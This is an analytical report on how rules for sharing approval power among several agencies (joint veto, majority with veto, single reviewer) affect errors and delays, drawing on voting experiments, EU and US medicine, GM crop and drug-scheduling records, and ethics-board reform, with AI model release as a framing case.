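A developer that can choose its regulator will not always pick the most lenient one, because customers may care who gave the approval. Suppose one country has a single agency and another has three agencies with a joint veto. All the agencies have the error rates used above and vote honestly. Customers will buy an approved model only if the chance that it is dangerous is below 1%.

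A developer with a good reputation, whose models customers believe to be dangerous only 1% of the time, will choose the single agency. Approval there lowers the chance of danger to about 0.2%, which is low enough for customers, and the developer has an 89% chance of getting it, compared with 72% under the joint veto. A less trusted developer, whose models are thought to be dangerous 5% of the time, has to face the joint veto. The single agency's approval would leave a 1.2% risk, which is too high for customers, while the joint veto's approval cuts the risk to about 0.06%. The stricter process therefore attracts the less trusted developers, because they need its approval more.

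This makes forum shopping look fairly harmless, but only because the customers bear the risk. If a model helps strangers carry out cyberattacks, the buyers may not mind, and then every developer will choose the lenient gate. Comparing the accident records of the two gates would also mislead, since the applicants differ. (How drug firms have in fact chosen between routes is a matter for the approval records.)

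### Why an ordinary "no" is useful

Majority with veto lets an agency record a doubt without stopping the release. *Get rid of unanimity rule* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2018) shows that such rules are Pareto superior to the unanimous rules in common use, which here means that everyone expects to do at least as well, and in some situations better.

Suppose nine members each have evidence that is right 70% of the time, and wrongly approving is as bad as wrongly rejecting. An ordinary no vote changes the result only when the other eight are split four to four. A member's own evidence should then break the tie, so members vote according to their evidence. A veto would also change the result when most members have found the proposal good, but the group ought to approve in those cases, so nobody wants to use it. The group makes the wrong choice about 10% of the time, compared with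 34% when strategic members vote under a joint veto.

Members use their vetoes when warnings are much more informative than reassurances. Suppose a member sees a warning in 30% of bad cases and only 1% of good ones. A warning is then 30 times as likely when the proposal is bad, while a reassurance is only about 1.4 times as likely when it is good. Eight reassurances multiply the odds that the proposal is good by about 16, which isn't enough to outweigh one warning. Every member who sees a warning should therefore veto, and the joint veto and majority with veto give the same results. This applies to an agency that has watched a model carry out an attack, but not to one with an ambiguous test score.

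Majority with veto has two weaknesses. First, if nobody ever casts an ordinary no, the option to do so is worthless, because a single no among eight approvals changes nothing, and the members may vote just as they would under a joint veto. Bouton and his co-authors think this outcome is unlikely to last, since it ends once some members start casting ordinary no votes. Second, an agency determined to block everything can do so under either rule, so majority with veto does not address the problem of single missions.

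Some international bodies already let members with a veto oppose a proposal without blocking it. Permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can do this, after intense early debate about whether dissent had to count as a veto. NATO and the South American trade bloc Mercosur instead require unanimity.

### What happened when people voted

Experimenters have tested these predictions by paying people to vote in groups. One of the first tests, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey's *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), compared majority rule with unanimity in groups of three or six and let some groups take a straw poll before voting. Under unanimity, many participants voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their own evidence pointed to innocence. Feddersen and Pesendorfer had described this behaviour, but their theory matched the individual votes better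 than the groups' decisions.

Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2016), in *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory*, show in more detail where the mismatch can arise. They ran 48 sessions of 18 students each in Bonn. In every round a computer chose a blue or a red jar at random, and each student privately saw one ball from it. Groups of nine then voted on the jar's colour without talking. Red was the status quo, so choosing blue corresponds to approval and seeing a red ball corresponds to an alarm. The students earned the same amount for a correct group decision whichever colour the jar was. They played 50 rounds, and the researchers analysed the last 25 to allow for learning.

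In one setting, a ball matched the colour of its jar 70% of the time. In the other, red balls were so rare in the blue jar that drawing a single one should have been enough to conclude that the jar was red. The table gives the share of wrong decisions, with the share expected from fully strategic voters in brackets.

| Rule | Both colours equally reliable | One red ball decisive |
|---|---|---|
| Majority approval | 12.3% (9.9%) | 29.3% (24.2%) |
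| Majority with veto | 12.7% (9.9%) | 13.3% (6.3%) |
| Joint veto | 38.3% (34.0%) | 10.0% (6.3%) |

Majority with veto did well in both settings, while each of the other rules failed badly in one. The joint veto did slightly better in the second setting, but the difference was not statistically significant. The students also used the veto sensibly. When both colours were equally reliable, fewer than 2% of their votes were vetoes. When one red ball was decisive, groups whose members simply voted the colour of their own ball would have been wrong 45% of the time, far more often than the students were.

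Total errors under the joint veto were close to what the theory predicts, but they were of a different kind. Strategic members who drew a red ball should have approved 77% of the time, but the students did so only 53% of the time. About 31% of the students always vetoed after a red ball, and 41% always approved. One explanation from Bouton and colleagues is that those who always vetoed were voting honestly while those who always approved were trying to compensate, which can't fully work when a single veto is final. As a result, the groups almost never approved when most of the balls were red, but they also refused nearly every time the balls were five to four in favour.

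The students' votes contradict Feddersen and Pesendorfer's most alarming prediction, that strategic voters with a joint veto would approve many bad proposals. With nine members, they should have approved about 20% of bad proposals and refused 48% of good ones. Since about half the jars were blue and nearly all the mistakes were refusals, the students must have refused roughly three-quarters of the good proposals and approved very few of the bad ones. If a false approval had been ten times as harmful as a false refusal, the joint veto's record would have been better than majority approval's, although students paid on those terms would presumably have voted differently.

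*An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (Goeree and Yariv, 2011) compared simple majority, two-thirds majority and unanimity, both in groups with common interests and in groups with conflicting ones. Without discussion, the rules produced different outcomes, as theory predicts. When members could talk first, the differences shrank considerably and decisions improved under every rule. Guarnaschelli and colleagues' straw polls had a similar effect. Goeree and Yariv's participants were also largely truthful when their interests conflicted, although theory predicts that they would slant what they reported. Talking was easy in the laboratory, but agencies may hold classified or commercially confidential findings that they can't share, and an agency that already has the votes it needs has less reason to keep explaining itself.

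Breitmoser and Valasek's own experiment reintroduces a reason for members to mislead each other. They paid members a bonus for voting one way regardless of what the group decided, and compared majority rule with unanimity at two sizes of bonus. Members exchanged messages about their evidence before voting. Under majority rule, an estimated 20% to 26% of participants free-rode by encouraging others to give up the bonus while voting for it themselves. Under unanimity, the estimated share was zero, and groups were more truthful and more often reached the best decision. Blame or credit for individual votes can therefore reverse the usual ranking of the two rules, which matters for agencies whose votes become public after an accident.

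Agencies differ from these participants in ways that would probably change the results. In the Bonn experiment everyone in a group earned the same for a correct decision, so no member had a separate mission to defend. Nobody had to pay for a ball, so the experiment could not test whether voters would neglect their reviews. Each ball was an independent piece of evidence, unlike three readings of one developer's safety report. The groups changed every round, so members could not build a reputation for raising false alarms or trade one approval for another. After every round the students learned the true colour of the jar, even when they had voted to keep the status quo. An agency that refuses a safe model may never find out, so it would get much less of the feedback from which the students learned when to hold back a veto.

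## Approval records for medicines and GM crops

Regulators of medicines and genetically modified (GM) crops have used several of these rules on thousands of real products, with much higher stakes than in experiments with paid students. Their files record how often agencies disagreed and what happened next. The files are weaker evidence about causes, because nobody assigned products to rules at random. If one system is slower or stricter than another, the reason may be the voting rule, the products, the companies or the budgets.

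In the United States, the FDA decides alone whether a medicine can go on sale, except that drugs with a potential for abuse also involve the Drug Enforcement Administration. The EU has two main routes. In the central route, a committee of national experts at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) gives an opinion, by majority vote if necessary, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, then issues a licence for the whole EU. In the other, one country assesses the medicine and the others may object. Medical devices and GM crops have separate rules.

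| System | Who approves | What one objector can do |
|---|---|---|
| US medicines | The FDA | No other agency votes |
| EU medicines, central route | The Commission, after a committee of national experts gives its opinion | Vote no, and possibly lose |
| EU medicines, lead-country route | Each country for its own market, relying on the lead country's assessment | Send the case to arbitration |
| EU medical devices | Any one private certifier | Act once the device is on sale |
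| EU GM crops | Member states by a large majority, or the Commission if they deadlock | Vote no, and help cause a deadlock |

### When one country leads and the others may object

The lead-country route has two versions. Under mutual recognition, a company that holds a licence in one country asks other countries to accept it. The first country sends them its assessment and the approved product information, and they have 90 days to recognise the licence. The decentralised procedure, which the EU added in 2004, is for companies that have no licence yet. The company applies in several countries at once, and one of them writes the first assessment for all of them.

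Another country can refuse to accept the assessment only if it sees a "potential serious risk to public health". If it cannot settle the matter with the lead country, the case goes to a coordination group of all the member states, which has 60 days to reach consensus. If the group fails, the EMA's committee for human medicines gives an opinion, and the Commission issues a decision that binds every country involved, so an objecting country that loses cannot keep the medicine off its own market.

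Ebbers, Langedijk and colleagues (2015), in *An analysis of marketing authorisation applications*, examined all 10,392 procedures that finished between 2006 and 2013. Countries referred 377 (3.6%) to the coordination group, and about 1% of applications went on to arbitration by the EMA's committee.

| Who settled the dispute | Cases | Approved | Refused or withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination group, by consensus | 272 | 239 | 33 |
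| EMA committee, by arbitration | 105 | 68 | 37 |
| Total | 377 | 307 | 70 |

Four in five disputes ended in approval. That fits the earlier calculation, in which a lone objection is usually to a safe product, although winning an arbitration doesn't prove that a medicine is safe. The table understates what objectors achieved, because Ebbers and colleagues did not count cases in which a country's objection led to narrower approved uses.

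The failure rate varied widely with the grounds for objection. When countries disputed the design of a company's trials, or whether a copy of a drug worked in the same way as the original, a third of the applications failed. All 19 medicines that faced objections only on safety grounds were approved. Of another 30 applications, where countries disagreed about the wording of the product information, only one failed. The law reserves objections for serious risks, but regulators have remained unsure what counts as one. Some evidently used the procedure to negotiate over text.

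Disputes fell from 14.5% of applications in 2006 to 1.6% in 2013. Ebbers and colleagues think that companies and regulators learned from earlier cases. Companies also moved to the decentralised procedure, which led to a dispute in 1.8% of cases, compared with 8.6% under mutual recognition. One possible reason is that a lead country that has already granted a licence is reluctant to reopen its product information. If so, agencies should consult each other before the lead agency commits itself. A less encouraging explanation is that a company without a licence has less to lose by withdrawing when it meets resistance, and can try again elsewhere.

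*Reflections on Decisions Made on the Well-Established Use of Medicinal Products* describes an application that ended in refusal. The company iQur wanted to sell capsules and tablets of the antiviral drug ribavirin, and relied on a rule that lets applicants cite long-established medical use. The dispute reached the EMA's committee in December 2007. The European Commission refused the licence in October 2008 because iQur had not shown enough systematic, documented use of the drug. Arbitration added about ten months.

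Formal disputes account for a small share of failures. The 70 applications that failed after a dispute make up 0.7% of all applications, but Ebbers and colleagues estimate from a survey of drug companies that about 11% failed earlier, when the lead country refused them or the company withdrew. The estimate is uncertain because only 16 of 58 companies answered, and the association of generic drug makers declined to take part, although generics made up 78% of applications. A separate count of applications in the Netherlands found a similar failure rate of 9.8%. If the estimate is roughly right, about sixteen applications failed without a formal dispute for each one that failed after one, so arbitration records alone greatly understate how often the system stopped a medicine.

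### Choosing who judges

A company on the lead-country route chooses where to apply, so it also chooses which countries can object. Five countries (the Netherlands, Germany, Denmark, the United Kingdom and Sweden) led the assessment of 69% of the medicines in the joint register. Among disputed applications, 29 of the 54 led by Denmark failed, compared with 4 of the 81 led by the Netherlands and none of the 37 led by Sweden.

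These figures do not reliably rank countries by strictness. A lenient lead country would send weaker applications to its neighbours, who would then overturn more of them, so Denmark's high failure rate could be a sign of leniency. The lead countries also handled different kinds of medicine. Ebbers and colleagues could not adjust for this because they did not know which country had led the applications that never reached a dispute.

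Disputed applications that failed involved a median of 5.5 other countries, compared with 8 for those that succeeded, even though every additional country makes failure more likely under a joint veto. Ebbers and colleagues suggest that companies anticipate objections and apply only in countries that they expect to agree. In the survey, applicants withdrew from at least one country in 20 of 208 procedures, and in 19 of those they still obtained licences in the remaining countries. The companies said that most of the withdrawals had nothing to do with safety. Still, a company that can drop one country and keep the rest of its market has much less to fear from an objection by that country's regulator.

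Unlike the less trusted developers in the earlier model, drug companies on this route probably have little reason to seek out a strict assessor for its reputation, because each country grants its own licence and patients seldom know which country led the assessment.

Manufacturers of medical devices, such as hip implants, have a freer choice of who approves their products. If a device needs outside certification, the manufacturer goes to a notified body, a private firm that a national authority has designated. A certificate from any one of these firms lets the manufacturer sell the device throughout the EU, without the agreement of a second certifier or country. A national authority that disagrees can act only once the device is on sale.

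This is the any-one rule, with the added problem that certifiers are paid by the manufacturers they judge. Using the invented error rates from earlier, one certifier would approve a dangerous device 20% of the time. If the maker could try up to ten certifiers whose errors were independent, at least one would approve it 89% of the time. That is an upper bound, because certifiers tend to catch the same flaws and current EU law requires makers to disclose earlier refusals. A company using the lead-country route for a medicine can also choose its assessor, but the other countries where it wants to sell can challenge the result before the medicine goes on sale there.

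### Review times at the FDA and the EMA

In recent comparisons, the FDA consistently finishes its reviews sooner than the EMA. *An Evaluation of the Swissmedic Regulatory Framework for New Active Substances* (Bujar, Dalla Torre di Sanguinetto and colleagues, 2023) compares medicines with new active ingredients approved from 2019 to 2021. *Japan's PMDA had shortest review times*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, gives 2024 figures from the same London research centre that collected the earlier data. *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs* covers drugs for rare diseases, and *New Oncologic Drugs from 2008 to 2023* covers cancer drugs.

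| Medicines | FDA, median days | EMA, median days | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| New active substances, 2019–2021 | 244 | 428 | 184 |
| New active substances, 2024 | 356 | 430 | 74 |
| Rare-disease drugs, 2020–2023 | 244 | 353 | 109 |
| Cancer drugs, 2008–2023 | 224 | 364 | 140 |

Very little of the gap seems to come from how the EMA's committee reaches agreement. When Bujar and colleagues counted only the time the agencies themselves spent on scientific assessment, the FDA took 184 days and the EMA 218. Those 34 extra days cover every difference in how the two agencies work, including the EMA's need to bring together experts from all the member states.

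*European priority review vouchers for neglected disease product development* reports that a standard EMA review took 412 days on average between 2015 and 2021. The EMA spent 194 of those days on assessment and 159 waiting for companies to answer its questions. The Commission then took about 60 days to turn the opinion into a licence. This last stage is the clearest delay caused by dividing the decision between two bodies, since the FDA's approval letter is itself the permission to sell.

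The FDA also puts many more drugs on a fast track. Of the rare-disease drugs approved in the United States, 90% went through an expedited programme, compared with 49% of those also approved in the EU. Accelerated review at the EMA took 230 days on average, 182 fewer than standard review, but 116 of the days saved came from companies spending less time answering questions. Better applications may explain part of that saving, since the EMA reserves the fast track for selected medicines.

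Agencies that decide alone can be slow. Five of the six regulators in the 2024 comparison are national agencies that need no other country's consent. Their median approval times range from 290 days in Japan to 444 in Switzerland, and the EMA's 430 falls within that range.

An agency's speed can also change a lot while the same bodies still have to agree. The Swiss agency Swissmedic cut its median time from 520 days in 2019 to 392 in 2021, mainly by limiting repeated negotiations over product information. According to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*, the FDA's median review took 26.6 months between 1980 and 1992, and 9.9 months in the decade after 2012. In between, Congress let the agency charge companies fees and tied the money to deadlines. The FDA's improvement of nearly 17 months is several times any gap in the table, so a legislature that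 wants faster decisions may gain more from paying for reviewers than from removing a vote.

For patients, the date of approval matters more than the length of the review, and it depends partly on when the company applies. Companies submitted their cancer drugs to the FDA first, but the median difference was only 24 days. *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* found that when both agencies approved a drug between 2013 and 2023, the EMA did so about five weeks later on average. This average is rough because it is calculated from calendar years alone and includes a few extreme cases, such as a drug that the EMA approved eleven years before the FDA.

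The EMA's committee rarely has to reject a medicine. In 2025, according to EMA's *Key figures in 2025*, it recommended 104 medicines and gave negative opinions on seven, while companies withdrew another 20, mostly because their data were too weak. One of the seven was Rezurock, a treatment for a complication of transplants, which the committee re-examined and gave a positive opinion in January 2026. Reversals like this are among the few visible signs that a refusal may have been wrong, though they don't prove it.

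### Why later safety problems do not settle the comparison

None of these comparisons follows medicines after approval, so they cannot show which system approves dangerous medicines more often. In 2025 the EMA's safety committee assessed 60 confirmed signals of possible new side effects, and 26 led to changes in the product information. These totals do not separate medicines by approval route. Calculating a rate of false approval for each route would also require knowing how many medicines it had on the market and for how long.

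Comparing safety withdrawals in the United States and Europe would also be difficult because an agency that approves a drug later can learn from patients elsewhere who have already taken it. Of the 1.7 million reports of suspected side effects that reached the EU's database in 2025, 64% came from outside the European Economic Area. The later agency would have fewer withdrawals even if its reviewers were no better at spotting danger beforehand. The two agencies also often judge the same company's trials, so similar withdrawal rates might reflect mistakes they share and would not show that the two approval systems are equally safe.

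### Majority voting on GM crops

There is a longer record of national authorities voting on individual GM crops. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) first assesses a crop. If EFSA finds it safe, the Commission drafts an approval, and representatives of the member states vote on the draft in a committee. Approving or rejecting it takes a qualified majority, currently at least 55% of the countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Any result in between counts as "no opinion", and the draft goes to a second vote. Ministers used to hold this vote, but an appeal committee now does. If the second vote also produces no opinion, the Commission may approve the crop itself.

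Smart, Blum and Wesseler (2015), in *EU Member States' Voting for Authorizing Genetically Engineered Crops*, collected the results of 61 first-round and 57 second-round votes between 2003 and 2015. Only one first-round vote and no second-round vote produced a qualified majority. The Council of the EU (2025) lists ten GM approvals that the Commission adopted in 2024, all after two votes that ended in "no opinion". CAP Reform's *GMO decision-making and the potential impact of Brexit* recalculated earlier votes without the UK, which had reliably supported approval, and found that the deadlocks would remain.

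The outcomes of these votes depend mostly on the default, meaning what happens when neither side has enough votes. In February 2014, according to Reuters' *EU executive set to back new GM crop, member states divided*, 19 of the 28 member states opposed a GM maize, but that was not enough to reject it. If approval had required votes from more than half the countries, the maize would have failed. The actual rule left the Commission free to approve it. This works much like a lead agency with consultation, except that a large enough coalition could stop the lead agency, and none has formed.

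Deadlock adds little time because it leads to a decision. The European Commission's *Follow up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026) gives the dates for one renewal. The chemical company BASF applied in March 2024 to keep importing its maize T25 into the EU. EFSA published a favourable opinion in August 2025. The member states deadlocked in December 2025 and again in January 2026, and the Commission renewed the permission in March 2026. The process took 718 days, most of them for the scientific assessment and only 88 after the first vote.

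GM crops for planting in the EU have fared very differently. European Biotechnology's *EU nations go on blocking GM crops* describes two insect-resistant maizes whose applications dated from 2005. EFSA found both as safe as conventional maize, but more than a decade later the countries were still voting on the applications. By 2015 the EU had approved one GM crop for planting and 61 for import and processing, while the United States had approved 115 for planting by 2014. The Commission could break a deadlock over planting as it does over imports, but it does not have to do so quickly, so a default that lets the lead agency act does not prevent delay when that agency prefers to wait.

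### What the countries were voting on

Condorcet's theorem assumes that each vote reflects evidence about the product. Smart and colleagues tested whether a country's vote depended more on the crop or on the country. In the second-round votes, a statistical model that used only the identity of the voting country scored 0.44 on a measure of fit that runs from 0 to 1. Adding the year, the developer's home region, and the crop's type, traits and intended use raised the score to only 0.47. In that round, Austria voted against every crop and the Netherlands voted for every one, so neither country's votes gave the other members evidence about any particular crop.

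Part of this has an innocent explanation. EFSA had already judged all these crops safe, so there may have been few real differences in safety for the votes to reflect. Countries may also have been voting on matters EFSA had not assessed, such as how GM crops affect farming. *How EU member states have tried (and failed) to reach agreement* (Mühlböck and Tosun, 2017) found that ministers were less likely to support a crop when their public was more worried about GM products. The minister's party also mattered, and ministers from agrarian parties voted according to the structure of their country's farm sector.

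Mühlböck and Tosun also explain why so many countries abstain. An abstention makes a majority against the crop harder to reach, so it works as a soft form of approval, but the government can tell its voters that it made no decision. Germany, the largest country, often abstained. Abstaining governments leave the unpopular decision to the Commission, which resembles the free-riding that Breitmoser and Valasek found under majority rule in the laboratory. The voting records alone cannot show how many governments privately wanted the crops approved.

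Medicines have a very different record, even though a committee of member states also votes on the Commission's medicine licences under a similar procedure. In 2024 that committee handled 415 drafts and approved all of them. Across every health and food safety committee, the Council of the EU counted 1,066 positive opinions and ten cases of "no opinion", all ten about GM crops.

One reason may be that the countries settle their differences over medicines earlier. Each member state appoints a member to the EMA's scientific committees, and *Improving Risk Assessment in the European Food Safety Authority* argues that this resolves scientific disagreements before the Commission receives an opinion. On GM crops, national authorities send comments to EFSA but don't take part in reaching its conclusion. GM crops are also far less popular than medicines, so the comparison can't isolate this effect.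 If the explanation is right, governments have less reason to contest an assessment that their own experts helped make.

### Attempts to end the deadlock

In 2015 the EU tried to make agreement easier by letting countries ban the planting of an approved GM crop on their own territory, and seventeen did. A country that had opted out had less reason to stop others from planting, but when the two maizes from 2005 came up again, a majority still voted against them. Smart and colleagues had predicted that the opt-out would not produce a qualified majority, because countries' positions hardly depended on the details of the application.

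In 2017 the Commission proposed changing the appeal committee's rules, including by ignoring abstentions when counting the majority. This would have made it harder for governments to allow a crop to be approved without openly taking a position. The Council and the European Parliament never adopted the proposal, and the Commission withdrew it in July 2025.

The European Parliament has objected to GM approvals in nearly a hundred resolutions since 2014 but cannot block them. In *Genetically modified maize NK603 × T25* (2026), it asked the Commission to repeal a renewal granted in June 2026 after two more deadlocked votes, and demanded a new procedure under which crops without a qualified majority would not be approved. That would reverse the current default and, judging by votes since 2003, stop nearly every GM import, including crops that EFSA considers safe.

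Member states can reach a qualified majority on GM policy when they vote on a general rule. In April 2026, after almost three years of negotiation, the Council adopted a position that would exempt many plants made with newer genetic techniques from the existing GM rules, according to Inf'OGM's *EU Council approves deregulation of GMOs/NGTs* (2026), a report from a campaigning news site. These plants would no longer need a vote by the member states, which had failed for two decades to agree on individual crops.

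## Reforms that removed or limited a second sign-off in medicine

Reforms are a closer test of a rule for sharing approval power than a comparison of the FDA with the EMA, because the same regulators handle the same kind of application before and after lawmakers change who has to agree. Three reforms in medicine removed or limited a veto.

| Reform | Who could hold things up before | Who can now |
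|---|---|---|
| US drug scheduling, 2015 | The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), for as long as it took | The DEA, with a 90-day deadline |
| US ethics review, 2018 and 2020 | Every hospital's ethics board, at its own hospital | One board for the whole study |
| EU clinical trials, 2022 | Every country, after its own full assessment | Every country, but on the science only for listed reasons |

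A simple before-and-after comparison cannot separate a reform's effect from other changes over the same period. Researchers can correct for this by also following a group that the reform did not apply to. *Estimation of the Prevalence of Delayed Dispensing Among Opioid Prescriptions* studied a 2019 Minnesota law that gave patients 30 days to fill an opioid prescription. It compared the change in late filling in Minnesota with the change in other states, so that a nationwide trend would not be mistaken for an effect of the law. None of the three reforms in the table seems to have been tested this well.

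### Classifying drugs that people might abuse

A US company cannot sell a new drug with a potential for abuse until the DEA has placed it in one of five schedules, which determine how strictly the government controls it. The FDA studies the drug's potential for abuse, and its parent, the Department of Health and Human Services, recommends a schedule. The DEA then applies the same eight-part test as the department, according to the House Judiciary Committee's report on the reform bill (2014). The DEA must accept the FDA's scientific and medical findings but may choose a different schedule. The health department also has a veto, because the DEA cannot control a drug if the department advises against any control (Marks, 2025, *Separation of Drug Scheduling Powers*).

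The DEA had no say in whether a drug was safe and effective. But the company had to wait for the DEA to settle a narrow question, and the DEA had no deadline, so it could hold back an approved medicine indefinitely just by being slow.

Fierce Pharma's *Epilepsy Patient Advocacy Groups Urge Passage of DEA Scheduling Legislation* describes a letter in which fifteen epilepsy organisations complained to congressional leaders about the delay between FDA approval and DEA scheduling. The groups put the average wait at 49.3 days in 1997–99 and 237.6 days in 2009–13. The longer wait would add almost 80% to the FDA's own median review time of 9.9 months. The groups were campaigning for a deadline, though, and their figures leave out 2000 to 2008. Waits also varied widely. According to Pink Sheet's *Merck Suvorexant Scheduled, But DEA Delays Remain an Issue* (2014), the DEA scheduled the sleeping pill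 suvorexant about two weeks after its approval in August 2014, while some other drugs had waited a year.

The *Improving Regulatory Transparency for New Medical Therapies Act* (2015) gives the DEA 90 days to issue a rule. The rule takes effect at once, and the public can comment afterwards. The House committee's version would have kept the comment period before the decision, so part of any gain in speed may come from moving the comments rather than from the deadline. The Act also dates a drug's approval from the DEA's rule, so waiting no longer uses up the company's protection from generic competition. RAPS reports that the drug company Eisai had sued the FDA over two drugs that waited a year for the DEA, and that a judge threw out the case.

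Under the Act, the FDA's approval still has no effect until the DEA acts, so the drug stays off the market if the DEA misses its deadline.

The DEA announces each decision in a rule titled *Schedules of Controlled Substances*, which also gives the date the FDA approved the drug. The waits below come from its rules on Syndros (2017), lasmiditan (2020), cenobamate (2020), lemborexant (2020), serdexmethylphenidate (2021), zuranolone (2023) and cipepofol (2026).

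| Drug | Use | FDA approval | DEA rule | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syndros | Nausea from chemotherapy | July 2016 | March 2017 | 265 |
| Lasmiditan | Migraine | October 2019 | January 2020 | 112 |
| Cenobamate | Epilepsy | November 2019 | March 2020 | 110 |
| Lemborexant | Insomnia | December 2019 | April 2020 | 109 |
| Serdexmethylphenidate | Attention deficit disorder | March 2021 | May 2021 | 66 |
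| Zuranolone | Postpartum depression | August 2023 | October 2023 | 88 |
| Cipepofol | Anaesthesia | May 2026 | August 2026 | 90 |

The average for the seven drugs is 120 days, about half the average for 2009–13 but more than twice the average for 1997–99. Whether the law looks like a success depends on which period is the baseline. The seven drugs are also only some of those the DEA has scheduled since 2015, and they may not be typical.

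A wait of more than 90 days doesn't prove that the DEA was late, because the 90 days start only when it has both the notice of approval and the health department's recommendation. For Syndros, the recommendation arrived after the approval. If the DEA met its deadline, it cannot have had both documents before 23 December 2016, almost six months after the FDA approved the drug. A deadline for one agency can leave the applicant waiting for the other. RPM Report's *New Scheduling Schedule*, on the first drug to go through the new process within the 90 days, already asked whether attention would turn to the FDA's timelines.

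For cipepofol, the DEA had the recommendation 23 days before the approval but published its rule on day 90. Its rule for zuranolone came on day 88. The deadline seems to have ended the very long waits while giving the DEA little reason to finish early. Companies' preparation also matters. Before the reform, experts quoted in Pink Sheet's *DEA Scheduling Delays Can Be Reduced With Early Studies, Frequent Sharing* advised companies to approach both agencies early. If more companies did so, waits would have shortened even without a law.

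These figures measure only speed, not whether the DEA's review makes patients or the public safer, and the cipepofol rule gives some reason to doubt that it does. The most direct human evidence was a trial run by the drug's maker, in which 40 recreational drug users liked cipepofol about as much as the anaesthetic propofol. The health department had already assessed that trial. The DEA also searched its own database of drugs identified by police laboratories and found no cipepofol, as one would expect of a drug never sold in the country. In at least five of the seven cases, the DEA chose the schedule the health department had recommended. Such a second review is prone to common-cause error, and Marks argues that the DEA should leave the science to the health department.

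Scheduling mistakes come to light slowly. *Mind the gap!* (2025), a paper on scheduling psychedelic drugs, calls the scheduling of a drug that no country has approved a "best guess". In August 2026, the DEA proposed moving suvorexant, lemborexant and a related sleeping pill to a looser schedule, according to its list of recent actions (DEA, 2026). It had scheduled suvorexant before the reform and lemborexant after it. If the proposal is right, the DEA was too strict both times, and the deadline made no difference. A drug in too loose a schedule would show up in figures on abuse and overdose, so the natural test of safety would be to compare those figures for drugs scheduled before and after 2015.

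### One ethics board in place of many

Medical research on people in the United States generally needs approval from an ethics board, called an institutional review board. Congress first required these boards for federally funded research in 1974, after the press revealed that government doctors in the Tuskegee study had left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. When a trial ran at many hospitals, each hospital's board reviewed the same plan. A board's refusal was milder than a joint veto because it kept the trial out of only that hospital. But a trial needs much the same plan everywhere, so a change that one board demanded could send the plan back to the other boards for another review.

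The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, has required a single ethics review board for most of its multi-site studies since January 2018. The Common Rule, a research ethics regulation shared by federal departments, has included a similar requirement since January 2020. According to *Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research*, officials wanted to end duplicate reviews without weakening protections for participants.

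*Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* shows where the time went under the old system in one study at 14 sites.

| Stage | Average days |
|---|---|
| Site receives the documents and applies to its board | 45.1 |
| Board approves | 14.3 |
| Site starts the study | 29.9 |

The boards accounted for only 16% of the 89 days, or about two weeks. A single review could have saved a site at most those two weeks, plus whatever part of the first 45 days went into preparing a separate application. The researchers attributed the boards' similar speed partly to the kind of study it was, which looked at how to improve care. Boards might well take longer over a risky new drug. The study also had no comparison group, since every site used its own board.

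Delay was only one complaint about the old system. *The IRB Reliance Exchange (IREx)* cites earlier research in which boards made contradictory demands about the same study, which can't all have been improvements. It also cites findings that duplicate reviews may make a study less likely to meet ethical standards. One possible reason is the free-riding described earlier. *The SMART IRB platform* says that critics saw delay "without demonstrable benefit" to participants. Both papers describe systems built to support single review, so their accounts of the old system are not neutral.

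The lack of a demonstrated benefit also means little if nobody has looked for one. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the investigative arm of Congress, found that the two agencies overseeing the boards had never assessed how well the boards protect participants, partly because no validated measure exists. The health department then asked its advisory committee on research ethics for help, and the committee approved recommendations on how to measure this protection that October (SACHRP, 2023). The old and new systems therefore have no safety records to compare.

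GAO tested the boards directly in an undercover investigation published in 2009. It invented a medical device and sent a trial plan to three independent boards, which are not part of any hospital or university. One approved the plan, and that board later agreed to stop reviewing new studies of FDA-regulated products and then closed. Three boards are too few to give an error rate, but the result shows why it matters who picks the board. The fake trial would not have been approved if all three had needed to agree, but an applicant free to choose one board could have found the lenient one.

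Single review makes the choice of board more important. Any board that meets federal requirements can review for every site if the institutions sign an agreement to rely on it. Independent boards "compete on speed and service", according to the think tank IFP, which favours their wider use. A reform meant to remove duplicate vetoes can therefore, in effect, move the system towards the any-one rule. GAO found that independent boards' share of research on investigational drugs rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021. The NIH policy can't explain all of that increase, because the period starts six years before the policy took effect and company-funded trials were already using central boards. Mergers have meanwhile left applicants with fewer independent boards to choose from.

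Inspections are the main check on a lenient board, and they are rare. The FDA averaged 133 a year between 2010 and 2021, and the health department's research protection office aims for three or four routine ones a year. At that rate, each of the country's roughly 2,300 boards would be inspected about once every 17 years.

There is little evidence on whether single review is faster. *Resources to assist in the transition to a single IRB model* noted that little had been published about the change before the Common Rule requirement took effect. By March 2023 more than 1,080 institutions had signed a standard agreement to rely on one another's reviews, yet *Implementation of single IRB review* describes persistent problems. There seems to be no published comparison of approval times before and after the mandate. Researchers could make one by using multi-site studies outside the mandate as the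 comparison group, but the pandemic began weeks after the Common Rule deadline and disrupted trials of every kind.

### One country leads on clinical trials in the EU

Companies used to apply separately to each EU country where they wanted to test a medicine. A directive in effect since 2004 was meant to align the national procedures, but *Embracing the European Regulation in The Netherlands* reports that trial authorisations fell by 25% between 2007 and 2011 and took 152 days on average. The financial crisis in the same years may also have contributed. Companies tended to run their trials in the countries with the shortest timelines and lowest costs, so they could leave out a slow or strict regulator, as they could when seeking a licence on the lead-country route.

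A new regulation replaced the directive on 31 January 2022. *ATMPs in oncology*, a review of cell therapies, describes the new procedure. The company sends one application through a shared online portal. One country, the reporting member state, leads the scientific assessment, and the other countries where the trial will run contribute to it. Each country judges ethical and local questions for itself and can still refuse a trial on those grounds.

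On the scientific part, a country can depart from the joint conclusion only if participants would get worse treatment than is normal there, if the trial would break certain national laws, or if the country has concerns about safety or the reliability of the data. The last ground is broad enough to cover most serious objections. If a country fails to decide in time, the joint conclusion counts as its decision. The American rule on drug scheduling works the other way, keeping a drug off the market until the DEA acts.

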